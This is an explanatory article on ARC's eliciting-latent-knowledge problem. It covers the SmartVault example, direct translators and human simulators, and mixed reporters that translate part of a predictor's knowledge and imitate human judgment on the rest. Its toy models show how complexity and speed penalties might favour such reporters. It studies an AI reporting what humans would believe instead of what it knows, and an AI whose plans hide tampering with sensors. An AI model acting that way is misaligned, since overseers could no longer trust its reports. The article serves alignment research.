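# Reporters that translate part of what an AI knows and imitate human judgment on the rest

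## The problem of getting an AI to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including things that the people asking cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, set out the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The knowledge is "latent" because it sits in the system's internal computation and may not show in its output. A natural remedy is a reporter, a model that reads the internal state of another AI and answers human questions about the world. Most discussion of ELK contrasts two reporters. A direct translator puts what the other AI has worked out into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. A mixed reporter translates part of what the AI knows and imitates human judgment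 on the rest.

The problem is still open. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes ELK as a fundamental obstacle that critics raise against any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that relies on an AI's honesty. Researchers also still use the contrast between translator and simulator, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

### The SmartVault

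ARC's running example is a vault that guards a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators that no human can operate it well, so an AI does. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera's observations and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. A search procedure tries many action sequences. Humans, or a model of their ratings, judge the forecast videos, and the vault carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

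The search therefore selects for good video, whether or not the diamond is safe. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake rates as highly as one that stops the thief. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC chooses not to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and partly because the owner would then be buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

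If the camera will show a diamond only because someone is going to hack it, a predictor that forecasts the video correctly must somehow have taken the hacking into account. An honest answer to "is the diamond in the room?" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the trick worked.

To get such answers, ARC imagines adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to figure out what is going on, and it answers questions in words. Humans cannot label the hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault, its actions are simple enough to follow, and any tampering with sensors is clumsy and easy to see. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still do so when the plans become too complicated for humans to follow. Christiano and colleagues found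 this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already understands the situation.

### How each reporter answers

To test the hope, ARC assumed that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable depends on another. Each variable comes with the probabilities of its values given the variables that point to it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state, and fixing the observed variables lets one infer the rest. ARC grants that real AI systems are messier, but the assumption is still a useful test case because a method meant to work however the predictor thinks has to work here too.

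Take three variables: *D* (diamond in room), *T* (camera tampered with) and *V* (video looks normal). Arrows run from *D* and *T* to *V*, so that

P(*D*, *T*, *V*) = P(*D*) × P(*T*) × P(*V* | *D*, *T*).

Suppose that the video looks normal exactly when the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the camera. A human who cannot follow the vault's actions might start, to pick illustrative numbers, with a 50% chance that the diamond survives and a 1% chance of tampering. Then a normal-looking video arrives, and the human infers

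P(*D* | *V*) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

The predictor's net contains more, so it can trace the same actions to a corrupted camera. It therefore gives *T* a probability near one and *D* a probability near zero. It forecasts the same normal video, but because the camera is corrupted.

Now someone asks whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator proceeds like this:

1. The predictor has inferred values for its own variables, among them those that describe a missing diamond and a hacked camera.
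2. The reporter applies to them a function that yields the value of the human's variable "diamond in room".
3. It reads off the answer: no.

The human simulator uses the same predictor differently:

1. It takes over only the observations, meaning the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the rest.
2. It enters these in a copy of the human's Bayes net and infers the other variables as a human would.
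3. It arrives at 99% and answers yes.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes both the direct translator and the human simulator as maps from the predictor's Bayes net to the human's. The simulator's map gets the observations right and infers everything behind them as a human would.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, argues that the human simulator differs from the direct translator in structure, not in a desire to please people, as its name might suggest. On this account, the human simulator is one example of a reporter that reasons for itself from the evidence instead of looking the answer up in the predictor. It fails on hard questions because the reasoning it learned from human-level questions does not extend to them. That seems right for the SmartVault, where neither reporter's definition mentions a motive. But the post concedes that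 human mistakes in the training data could push an AI towards predicting human opinion itself.

### Why correct labels do not separate them

Let *h*(*x*) be the answer a human gives in situation *x*, and let *t*(*x*) be the direct translator's answer. Humans supply the labels, so the training loss measures how far the reporter's answers are from *h*(*x*). The human simulator outputs *h*(*x*), so it has zero loss in every situation. The direct translator also has zero loss when *t*(*x*) = *h*(*x*), which is true wherever the predictor and the human both have the facts right. ARC chose the training situations so that humans would have the facts right.

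| Situation | Diamond in the room? | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: theft in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| Training: theft with clumsy, visible tampering | No | No | No | No |
| Later use: theft with undetectable tampering | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The translator and the simulator give different answers only in the last row, and that case cannot appear in training with a correct label because the humans who write the labels would get it wrong. If it appeared with their mistaken label, training would penalize the translator for answering correctly and favor the simulator, which would copy the mistake. ARC mostly sets such errors aside, reasoning that there are several ways to make them rare and that the two reporters would still tie if every label were correct. Other influences on training,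 such as a preference for simple or fast reporters, would then break the tie.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model training with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. The evaluator in their model rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, then every AI that performs optimally in training is dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then a training strategy that does not discriminate between equally capable AIs may produce either an honest AI or one that simulates the evaluator. Their example is an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every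 label is right, the labels fit both an AI that has learned to spot bad code and one that has learned to spot code the engineer would call bad. These AIs would give different answers about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem for perfect labels establishes a possibility without quantifying it. It applies only to strategies that judge an AI by its behaviour, so a method that examines how the reporter computes its answers could in principle avoid its conclusion.

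### Whose judgment the human simulator simulates

To get better labels, ARC considers having a human operate the vault and label the result, so that the labels come from the person who planned the tampering and not from an observer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets some labels wrong, but a reporter that reasons within human concepts as thoroughly as possible checks all hundred weaknesses and gets them right. This second reporter would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human understands.

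The next step is to give the humans AI assistants that help them learn. This moves the boundary again but doesn't remove it. ARC worries that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its loss, may pick up some knowledge far more easily than anyone can turn it into a form humans understand. A reporter could then match every label by reasoning with the best picture of the world that humans can understand, and still fail where the predictor knows more.

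ARC also calls this stronger reporter a "human simulator", so "human" here means the best judgment the labelers can reach, including with AI help. Friedl and colleagues prefer "evaluation simulator" because the mechanism that checks the answers need not be a person.

### Ontology mismatch

The direct translator depends on a function from the predictor's variables to the human's, which has so far been assumed in the example. An ontology is the set of concepts a reasoner uses to describe the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's concepts do not match human ones.

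In ARC's illustration, the human has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. In this case, it is easy to write down a translation that searches the positions for the diamond and checks which of the human's values its coordinates fall under.

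Other mismatches are harder. ARC works through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells. Humans see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, from which they infer objects, including one of size five that drifts diagonally. To say whether such an object is at a certain place, the direct translator must identify the pattern of cells that makes up the object, then add up the probability of every history in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator doesn't need the pattern, because it converts each history into block counts and predicts what a human would infer from them.

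Christiano and colleagues do not expect real mismatches to be this tidy. They worry more about a predictor whose internal workings a human would not recognise as concepts at all. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the AI and its developers share one set of variables. They also ask what an honest answer would be when a question is about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

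### Narrow questions, and what counts as knowing

ARC limits the problem to what it calls narrow elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. This leaves out new concepts and borderline cases. For example, if tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks for a random number, ARC would accept the answer that he said it by chance. But if part of Bob's brain is gone and a machine there makes him say that the capital of France is Paris, "he learned it in school" is plainly false, and a narrow solution must not produce that answer.

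Christiano and colleagues think narrow elicitation may be enough for safety, because humans who can reliably find out whether they are safe and in control can leave deeper questions to their wiser future selves. However, narrow elicitation does not detect subtle manipulation by means humans cannot conceive of. ARC admits this and hopes to handle such manipulation in some other way.

A reporter fails only if it gives a wrong answer when the AI knew better, so ARC also needs some account of knowing. It offers an informal test and no definition. Suppose that the AI answers "no" when asked whether anyone tampered with the camera. These conditions together suggest that it knew the answer was "yes":

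- The question is plainly about something real, and the two answers are far apart.
- Tampering has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
- The AI understands how people use the words involved, and it answers correctly in cases where humans can tell.
- Whether there was tampering matters to the task the AI was optimising, and some feature of its computation reliably tracks tampering and improves its performance for that reason.
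- In this particular case the same feature made its forecast right. It forecast a diamond on the screen, and with a working camera the screen would have shown an empty pedestal.

ARC does not claim that knowledge requires all of this, and it leaves the final decision to human judgment. Friedl and colleagues give a more precise criterion, which counts an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model. This assumes that the human's variable appears in that model, so ARC's looser test is the one that can still be applied when the AI's ontology differs from the human's.

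### Pure types

The direct translator and the human simulator each follow one procedure for every question in every situation, but training doesn't require a reporter to do this. The loss depends only on how each answer compares with its label. On the training data *t*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) are equal, so a reporter that gives *t*(*x*) for some questions and *h*(*x*) for others also has zero loss, however it divides them up. For example, it might translate when asked where the diamond is and simulate when asked about the camera. Christiano and colleagues note that "many different reporters will receive a good loss", and that some of these will behave badly outside the training data.

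## What a mixed reporter is and how its answers are computed

A mixed reporter can translate and can simulate, and something decides which of the two supplies each answer. Whatever decides this is the switch. To write it down, let *q* be a question and let *z* be the predictor's internal state in some situation, including the observations. Let *t*(*q*, *z*) be the direct translator's answer and *h*(*q*, *z*) the human simulator's, which depends on *z* only through the observations. The switch *g*(*q*, *z*) equals 1 or 0, and the mixed reporter's answer is

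*r*(*q*, *z*) = *t*(*q*, *z*) if *g*(*q*, *z*) = 1,

*r*(*q*, *z*) = *h*(*q*, *z*) if *g*(*q*, *z*) = 0.

A switch that always equals 1 gives the direct translator, and one that always equals 0 gives the human simulator.

The formula alone is too broad to define a mixed reporter. When a question has only two possible answers and the translator and the simulator disagree, any answer matches one of them, so even a reporter that tossed a coin would satisfy the formula. The definition therefore has to refer to how the reporter produces its answers. A reporter is mixed if it gets some answers by reading off the predictor's conclusions and others by reasoning from the observations as a human would. It need not contain a separate part that computes *g*. In a neural network, the switch may be only a pattern in which of the two computations determines the output.

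A reporter can also read the predictor's state without translating any of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a summary of a contest for ELK proposals, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state even when the video stays the same. A reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a random seed. It would sample a world according to the probabilities a human would assign after seeing the video, then describe that world. Its answers would vary with the state without reflecting what the predictor had inferred.

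A correct answer to a hard question doesn't prove translation either. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter that reasons for itself, slightly differently from humans, may get a few questions right that humans cannot answer. The same post raises the opposite possibility, that the predictor has worked out what people will think and that this is easier to translate than the facts. A reporter that translated those predicted opinions would look up its answer in the predictor, as a translator does, but this report counts it as simulation because the answer is a human's opinion.

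### Translating one variable at a time

The two ways of answering correspond to two maps between world models, which Paul Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021) sets out. (The ELK report later superseded this post.) The human has a set *S* of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution *P* over them, and a function *O* that gives the video each history would produce. The AI has its own versions, *S*′, *P*′ and *O*′. An honest answer relies on a map *c* that takes a history in the AI's terms to the corresponding history in human terms, for example by grouping small parts into objects or by sorting plants into the categories people use. The human simulator relies instead on an indirect map:

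*c*\*(*s*′) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′)).

It takes a history from the AI's model, works out what video that history would produce, and then calculates which human histories could have produced that video and how probable each one is.

In the example from Christiano's post, *c* distinguishes a real cat in the room from a hacked video of a cat, while *c*\* maps both to the history with a real cat.

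A human history consists of many variables, such as where the diamond is, whether the door is open and whether the camera works. The post treats *c* as one object, but the map has a component for each variable, and a reporter could have learned only some components. For the remaining variables, it can fall back on *c*\*, which requires only the video and the human's model.

A mixed reporter can also combine translation and simulation within a single answer. Christiano and colleagues describe both pure reporters as answering from whichever of the human's variables a human would consult. The question "Did a thief leave through the door?" involves both the state of the door and the fate of the diamond. If the reporter can translate only the state of the door, it has to simulate the human's judgment about the diamond, so the switch must be set for each variable rather than once for the whole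 question.

A partial translator leaves some *human* concepts untranslated, even though the predictor has the information needed to translate them. A complete translator also leaves things out, but only what the human's model can't express. If that model has no bacteria in it, *c* can turn an infection into "Alice is sick" but must drop the details of which bacteria live where.

### What the switch can depend on

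A partial translator either translates what the predictor knows or imitates human judgment, depending on the concept a question is about. For example, it might translate the diamond's position, because the predictor's coordinates are enough for that, but imitate human judgment about whether something was "tampered with", because that concept covers loose cables, altered software and many other physical events that have nothing simple in common.

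For some concepts, even the right translation is unclear. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame flu on miasma, or bad air, and an AI that explains it by viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, ARC would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern these people call miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, the AI should say no, although the people asking might still infer miasma. A partial translator that translated "ill" and simulated "miasma" would answer yes in both cases. ARC would not count this as a failure of narrow elicitation, because the human concept is too vague to support a definite answer. The same behavior with a concept as definite as theft would be a failure.

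The switch can also depend on the type of question. Christiano and colleagues consider training separate reporters for different kinds of questions, such as one that answers only questions about which places contain diamonds. If some of these turned out to be translators and others simulators, the collection would be a mixed reporter, and its switch would be the rule that sends each question to the reporter for its kind.

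A reporter might also translate answers to questions about what is the case and simulate answers to questions about why. Suppose someone replaces a chair with an identical-looking one at 7:05. By ARC's standard, it would be plainly wrong to say at 7:06 that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. A reporter could correctly translate where the chair stands and what it is made of, but still simulate the explanation and answer that nothing has happened. This matters because ARC most wants ELK to distinguish a normal-looking scene with an ordinary history from one that somebody arranged.

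Even the wording of a question could determine whether the reporter translates or simulates. Suppose the diamond has gone but a human would believe it is still there. If the reporter translates "Has the diamond left the building?" but simulates "Is the diamond still in the building?", it will answer yes to both. A partial translator would not do this, because both questions concern one variable. The formal model of Friedl and colleagues also excludes this case. Each variable in it has exactly one name, and a question consists of that name, so the model does not distinguish the type of question from the concept. The model also covers only questions about the values of variables, not questions about causes.

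Finally, a reporter can translate the answer to a question in one situation and simulate the answer to the same question in another. The Alignment Research Center describes reporters that switch "based on how knowledge is represented internally". For example, a predictor for the Game of Life might forecast some regions cell by cell and others in terms of gliders, the five-cell objects that drift diagonally. A reporter might have a translator only for the glider method. When asked whether there is a glider in a certain place, it would translate if the predictor had treated that region as gliders, and otherwise infer the answer from the block totals that humans see. The person asking could not tell from the answer whether the reporter had translated or inferred it.

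The Alignment Research Center also considers a reporter that chooses which parts of the predictor's state to read and is penalized for reading more. On some inputs, the reporter may need only a few parts to work out what a human will believe, but more to work out the truth. It would then imitate human judgment on those inputs and could translate the predictor's knowledge on the rest.

Friedl and colleagues' definition of an agent allows for mixed reporters, though they do not discuss them. They define an agent as a map that assigns a policy, meaning a way of answering, to every distribution of situations. An agent can therefore answer honestly under one distribution and simulate the evaluator under another. They call a policy honest if all its answers are honest, and an agent honest if all its policies are. By this standard, a mixed reporter can give many honest answers, and even have honest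 policies, without being an honest agent.

An unlimited number of switches are possible, but most are not worth worrying about. Christiano and colleagues set aside a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect realistic regularization (training pressures such as a preference for simplicity) to prevent it. A switch that depends on the concept involved, or on how the predictor stores a fact, is harder to dismiss because some concepts and ways of storing facts take more work to translate than others.

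The value of the translation depends on when the switch selects it. A reporter that translates whenever a human could have worked out the answer, and simulates otherwise, always gives the human simulator's answer, because the two answers are equal whenever it translates. It may contain a working translator and use it often, but it never tells people anything they would not have concluded themselves. A reporter that simulated only where the human would be right, and translated otherwise, would be as accurate as the direct translator.

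### Informed and uninformed simulation

A partial translator can either simulate human judgment on each concept it does not translate, as if it had translated nothing, or reason about those concepts as a human would after learning the translated facts. A reporter that does the latter is an informed simulator.

Let *H*₁, …, *H*ₙ be the variables in the human's model, let *K* be the set of those that the reporter translates, and let *c*ₖ(*z*) be their translated values. Let *v* be the video. For a variable *H*ⱼ outside *K*, the uninformed reporter gives

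P(*H*ⱼ | *V* = *v*),

and the informed simulator gives

P(*H*ⱼ | *V* = *v*, *H*ₖ = *c*ₖ(*z*)),

where *H*ₖ stands for all the translated variables together. Both probabilities come from the human's model. If the reporter translates nothing, the two formulas are the same and both describe the human simulator. As the reporter translates more, the informed simulator's answers about everything else can change, whereas the uninformed reporter's answer about *H*ⱼ stays where it was until *H*ⱼ itself joins the translated set.

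The formula assumes that the translated facts are certain. If the predictor gives one a 90% probability, the informed simulator can compute the human's answer for the case where the fact is true and the case where it is false, then average the two answers with weights of 90% and 10%.

### An example: the door and the camera

The numbers in this example are invented. In the human's model, someone opens the vault door 10% of the time. A theft follows half of these openings and never happens otherwise. Independently, someone tampers with the camera 1% of the time, which makes it show a safe diamond whatever happens. Otherwise, the camera shows any theft. In fact, a thief has opened the door, tampered with the camera and taken the diamond. The predictor has inferred all this and forecasts a video that shows the diamond safe.

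The direct translator reads off the theft and reports a chance of 100%. The other answers are easiest to derive with odds, which here means the probability of theft divided by the probability of no theft. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the video as

odds before the video × P(safe-looking video | theft) / P(safe-looking video | no theft).

Before seeing the video, the human puts the chance of theft at 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so the odds are 5 to 95, or 1/19. If there was a theft, the video looks safe only if someone tampered with the camera, which has a probability of 1/100. If there was no theft, the video certainly looks safe. The four cases then work out as follows:

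- **Nothing translated.** The odds are 1/19 × 1/100 = 1/1,900, a chance of about 0.05%. This is the human simulator's answer.
- **Door translated.** With the door open, theft starts at even odds. The video counts against it as before, so the odds are 1 × 1/100, a chance of about 1%.
- **Tampering translated.** A hacked camera shows a safe diamond in any case, so the video is no longer evidence. The odds stay at 1/19, a chance of 5%.
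- **Both translated.** The odds are 1 × 1, a chance of 50%.

The last three are the informed simulator's answers. The table adds each reporter's answers about the door and the camera, along with the uninformed versions.

| Reporter | Door opened | Camera tampering | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Human simulator | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| Translates the door, uninformed | 100% | 1.1% | 0.05% |
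| Translates the door, informed | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Translates tampering, uninformed | 5.3% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Translates tampering, informed | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| Translates both, uninformed | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Translates both, informed | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Translates theft only, informed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Which variables the reporter translates matters more than how many. An informed simulator that translates the door and the tampering has two of the three facts but still gives an uncertain answer about the theft. One that translates only the theft gets all three right, because in the human's model a theft requires an open door, and a theft that the video fails to show also requires tampering. If the reporter translates only one of the two clues, the probability of theft is five times as high with the tampering as with the open door. This is because a human who learns only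 that the door is open still trusts the video showing the diamond safe, while tampering removes the reason to trust it. Translating a hundred variables that have no bearing on theft, such as the color of the walls, would leave the answer at 0.05%.

The uninformed reporters contradict the human's own model. That model puts the chance of theft at 1% if the door opened and the video looks safe. A reporter that is certain the door opened but still puts theft at 0.05% is too low by a factor of about 19. One that translates both the door and the tampering is too low by a factor of 950. It reports that the camera is hacked but gives a chance of theft that makes sense only if the camera is probably working. An informed simulator cannot contradict the human's model like this, because all its answers come from that model, updated on the facts it translates. Its answers can still be badly wrong. For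 example, the informed simulator that translates only the door puts the chance of theft at 1% when the diamond is gone.

These contradictions appear only if the reporter gives probabilities. Friedl and colleagues apply their criterion of honesty to plain assertions of a single value, because today's language models usually answer that way. In that format, the reporters that translate only the door say that the door opened and that there was no theft. A human who had learned about the door would say the same, so the difference between 1% and 0.05% disappears.

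Informed simulation also depends on the human's model being right about how the facts connect. Suppose the thief tunneled through the floor and never touched the door. An informed simulator that translated only the closed door would report a 0% chance of theft, lower than the human simulator's 0.05%, so translating a true fact would make its answer worse. If it translated both the closed door and the theft, the human's model would give that combination a probability of zero, so the formula would yield no answer about the camera.

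### Translation as an ingredient

A reporter may also be able to translate everything but not always use the translation. Christiano and colleagues consider this possibility when they discuss penalizing computation and checking answers for consistency. They doubt that these pressures would make honesty exactly the best policy in training. They would be satisfied with a reporter that can translate, because translation helps it do well in training, even if it sometimes does something else. They think this might solve the hardest part of the problem, since someone might then be able to extract the translator from the reporter.

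One of ARC's counterexamples shows how a reporter could combine the two kinds of reasoning without choosing between them in advance. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, the reporter looks for an argument that the diamond is there and also for an argument that the human will believe it is there. As soon as it finds either one, it answers yes. ARC uses it as an example of a shortcut that saves computation. Its answers, if it finds every such argument, are these:

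| What happened | Translated answer | Simulated answer | Reporter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, video looks safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond safe, video looks like a theft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, video shows the theft | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, video looks safe | No | Yes | Yes |

This reporter is more accurate than the human simulator because it is right in the second row, where a misleading video would make a human believe that the diamond was gone. But it misses every hidden theft, just as the human simulator does, because its translation can correct a false alarm but never raise a true one. The switch *g* equals 1 exactly when the translated answer is yes, so what the reporter does with a translation depends on the translated answer.

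## When mixing is the cheapest way to answer

If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator, the human simulator and every mixture of the two fit them equally well, so the labels can't determine which one training produces. Friedl and colleagues leave open what does. They assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, so their framework ignores differences in how much computation agents need. Real reporters have a limited number of weights and limited time to compute, and developers often add regularization to favor simpler or faster models.

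Christiano and colleagues write this pressure into the quantity that training minimizes:

loss on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts (0.1 in their sample code). The penalty could be the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights, a rough measure of complexity, or the time the reporter takes to answer. Since the loss is the same for all the candidates, training ends with whichever has the lowest penalty.

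They use this to compare the two pure reporters. The toy models below, which use invented numbers, add mixtures to the comparison. In these models, a mixture does much better with a time penalty than with a complexity penalty.

### If the penalty is on complexity

A direct translator has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. A human simulator has to specify the whole human model, including how the concepts relate to one another, but it does so only once.

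Some concepts need a more complex translator than others. In the Game of Life example, the humans recognize five kinds of object with definite behavior, such as one that flickers and two that travel. They sort whatever confuses them into two further categories, "active" and "stable". The translator has to store the pattern of cells for each object, so each object adds complexity in proportion to its number of cells. Translating "active", which covers patterns that grow and shrink at random, might take a long list of cases.

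Suppose that there are *n* concepts. In this section, the letters stand for costs:

- *H* is the cost of specifying the human model.
- *s* is the extra cost of each concept that the reporter simulates.
- *t*ᵢ is the cost of translating concept *i*.
- *g* is the cost of the switch.

If a mixture translates the concepts in a set *K* and simulates the rest, the total complexities are:

simulation = *H* + *n* × *s*

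translation = sum of all *t*ᵢ

mixture = *H* + sum of *t*ᵢ over *K* + *s* × (number of concepts outside *K*) + *g*

Subtracting the mixture from simulation gives

sum of (*s* − *t*ᵢ) over *K* − *g*.

A mixture and a pure simulator both contain the human model, so *H* cancels when we compare them. The mixture therefore beats pure simulation only if its total savings on concepts with *t*ᵢ below *s* exceed *g*, the amount the switch adds. To beat pure translation as well, it must save more than *H* + *g* on the concepts it simulates.

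For example, suppose the translation costs for three SmartVault concepts are 5 for whether the door is open, 20 for where the diamond is, and 400 for whether anyone has tampered with the camera, with *H* = 100 and *s* = 3. Pure simulation costs 100 + 9 = 109 and pure translation costs 425. The best mixture translates only the door and costs 111 plus the switch, which is more than pure simulation. If translating the door cost 1 instead of 5, the mixture would cost 107 plus the switch, and it would beat pure simulation if the switch cost less than 2.

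It may be rare for translation to take fewer bits than *s*. Once the reporter contains the human model, simulating another concept only requires a label that picks out one of that model's variables. If the model has a million variables, the label takes about 20 bits. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ variables. Even if one of them corresponded exactly to the human concept, its label would take about 43 bits. The label could be shorter if the predictor stores the concept somewhere prominent, but pointing into the larger model generally takes more information.

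The result changes if developers train a separate reporter for each kind of question. Each reporter that simulates then needs its own copy of the human model, for a total of 100 + 3 = 103. Translation takes less than this for the door and the diamond, but not for tampering, so training would produce two translators and a simulator. Together they total 128, more than the 109 for a single simulator, but the combined total doesn't affect the result because each reporter is trained separately.

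Christiano and colleagues hope that even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could train a general reporter to agree with it. But in this example, developers could not tell from the labels which of the three reporters was the simulator.

### If the penalty is on time

A human simulator has to work through the whole human model to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. Let *h* be the time that simulation takes for each question, and let *t*ᵢ now be the time that translation takes for a question about concept *i*. If the questions are spread evenly over the concepts, the average times are:

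simulation = *h*

translation = mean of *t*ᵢ

mixture = mean of min(*t*ᵢ, *h*) + *g*

The mixture uses whichever method is faster for each concept, and *g* is the time the switch adds to each question. With the same numbers as before and *h* = 100, the times before the cost of the switch are:

| Reporter | Door | Diamond | Tampering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 5 | 20 | 400 | about 142 |
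| Human simulator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixture | 5 | 20 | 100 | about 42 |

The mixture is fastest if the switch takes less than about 58 units of time per question. Mixing gained nothing under the complexity penalty, because a reporter that has the human model for one concept can reuse it for the others with little added complexity. But simulating the human takes time on every question, so the reporter saves time whenever it can translate quickly instead.

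A reporter doesn't need to determine in advance which method is faster. It could alternate between the two, one step at a time, and give whichever answer it reaches first. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method, for an average of about 83, which is still less than the simulator's 100. In training, the two methods give the same answer, so stopping at the first one doesn't reduce accuracy.

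The average also depends on what people ask. Suppose that only 1% of the questions are about tampering and the rest are split equally between the door and the diamond. Pure translation then takes about 16.4 on average and the mixture takes about 13.4 plus the switch, so pure translation would be fastest if the switch took more than 3. In this model, a dataset with few questions about concepts that are slow to translate favors an honest reporter. But a reporter that simulated human judgment on those few questions would lose little speed, so any small saving elsewhere could make it the fastest again.

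### Which measure of speed

The result depends on using the average time. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a forum post skeptical of selecting models for speed, distinguishes several measures, including the average number of steps over a set of inputs and the largest number of steps on any input. The slowest answer takes the translator 400 units, the simulator 100, and the mixture 100 plus the time for the switch, so a penalty on the slowest answer would favor the simulator.

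Another measure is the size of a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates that computes the answer. A circuit for the mixture must contain both methods, even though only one supplies each answer. If the numbers above are also gate counts, the simulator needs 100 gates and the mixture needs 125 plus the switch, so this measure also favors the simulator.

An ordinary neural network, like a circuit, does the same amount of work on every input. Christiano and colleagues point out that a time penalty works only if the reporter's weights control how long it spends on an input. They mention adaptive computation time, which lets a network vary how many steps it takes. The argument for expecting a mixture because it is faster therefore applies only to reporters that can stop early or skip parts of their computation.

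### Combining the two penalties

Developers are unlikely to penalize time alone. *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that a strong enough preference for speed produces a lookup table that memorizes the training answers. One commenter replies that in some models of computation, lookup time grows with the size of the table. In another example from the post, balls bounce around in a box and collide only with near neighbors during training. A speed penalty favors a model that checks only for those collisions, and this model fails once the balls mix. A simplicity penalty favors one rule for all collisions. The post suggests that more varied training data or a mixture of the two penalties might solve this problem.

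Suppose that the penalty is the complexity plus μ times the average time, where μ sets how much speed matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each translation has the same cost in complexity as in time. The candidates then look like this, before the cost of the switch:

| What the reporter translates | Complexity | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 109 | 100 |
| The door | 111 | about 68 |
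| The door and the diamond | 128 | about 42 |
| Everything | 425 | about 142 |

If μ is below about 0.06, the pure simulator has the lowest total. Between 0.06 and 0.64, the reporter with the lowest total translates only the door, and above 0.64 it also translates the diamond. Translating tampering never lowers the total, because it adds to both terms. A stronger preference for speed therefore makes the reporter translate more concepts, but it never produces a direct translator. Above 0.64, the reporter answers honestly about the door and the diamond but simulates the answer about tampering, which matters most in the SmartVault.

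Christiano and colleagues argue that we would get a direct translator only if no other change to the simulator could save more time for the complexity it adds. *Musings on the Speed Prior* considers this the weakest part of their argument, since the translator may be so much more complex that the time it saves does not make up for it. This objection does not apply to a partial translator's simplest concepts, because each concept has to save only enough time to justify the complexity it adds.

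### What the toy model leaves out

The model treats each concept separately, but translations can share work. A reporter that has learned how the predictor represents positions could use that knowledge to translate concepts about the door, the diamond and the thief. The first translation would take a lot of work and later ones little, so a reporter might translate a whole group of related concepts or none of them.

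It also leaves out informed simulation. Translating the state of the door may further shorten the computation by simplifying the reasoning about everything that depends on the door. But an informed simulator needs additional machinery to combine its translated facts with the human model.

A simulator that reasons as well as it can will spend longer on hard questions, so simulation doesn't take a fixed amount of time. Both a simulator and a translator can also accept a few wrong answers in exchange for a lower penalty.

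Finally, gradient descent does not search all possible reporters for the one with the lowest penalty. One commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that the most important influence is how likely a computation is to arise from the network's random starting weights, whether or not it is simple or fast. Changes to the predictor during training, or mistakes in the labels, could also leave in place a mixture that doesn't have the lowest penalty. The toy model therefore shows which mixtures a given penalty would favor, but only suggests which ones training would find.

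### Stopping as soon as an answer is available

Christiano and colleagues describe a mixture that arises from a more refined speed penalty. The predictor works in stages and produces the forecast video last. The reporter can read any part of the predictor's computation, but it is penalized for all the computation needed to produce what it reads. The human simulator needs the finished video, so its penalty should cover the predictor's whole computation, whereas the direct translator can read the facts as soon as the predictor has computed them. The penalty also includes the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's reasoning without penalty.

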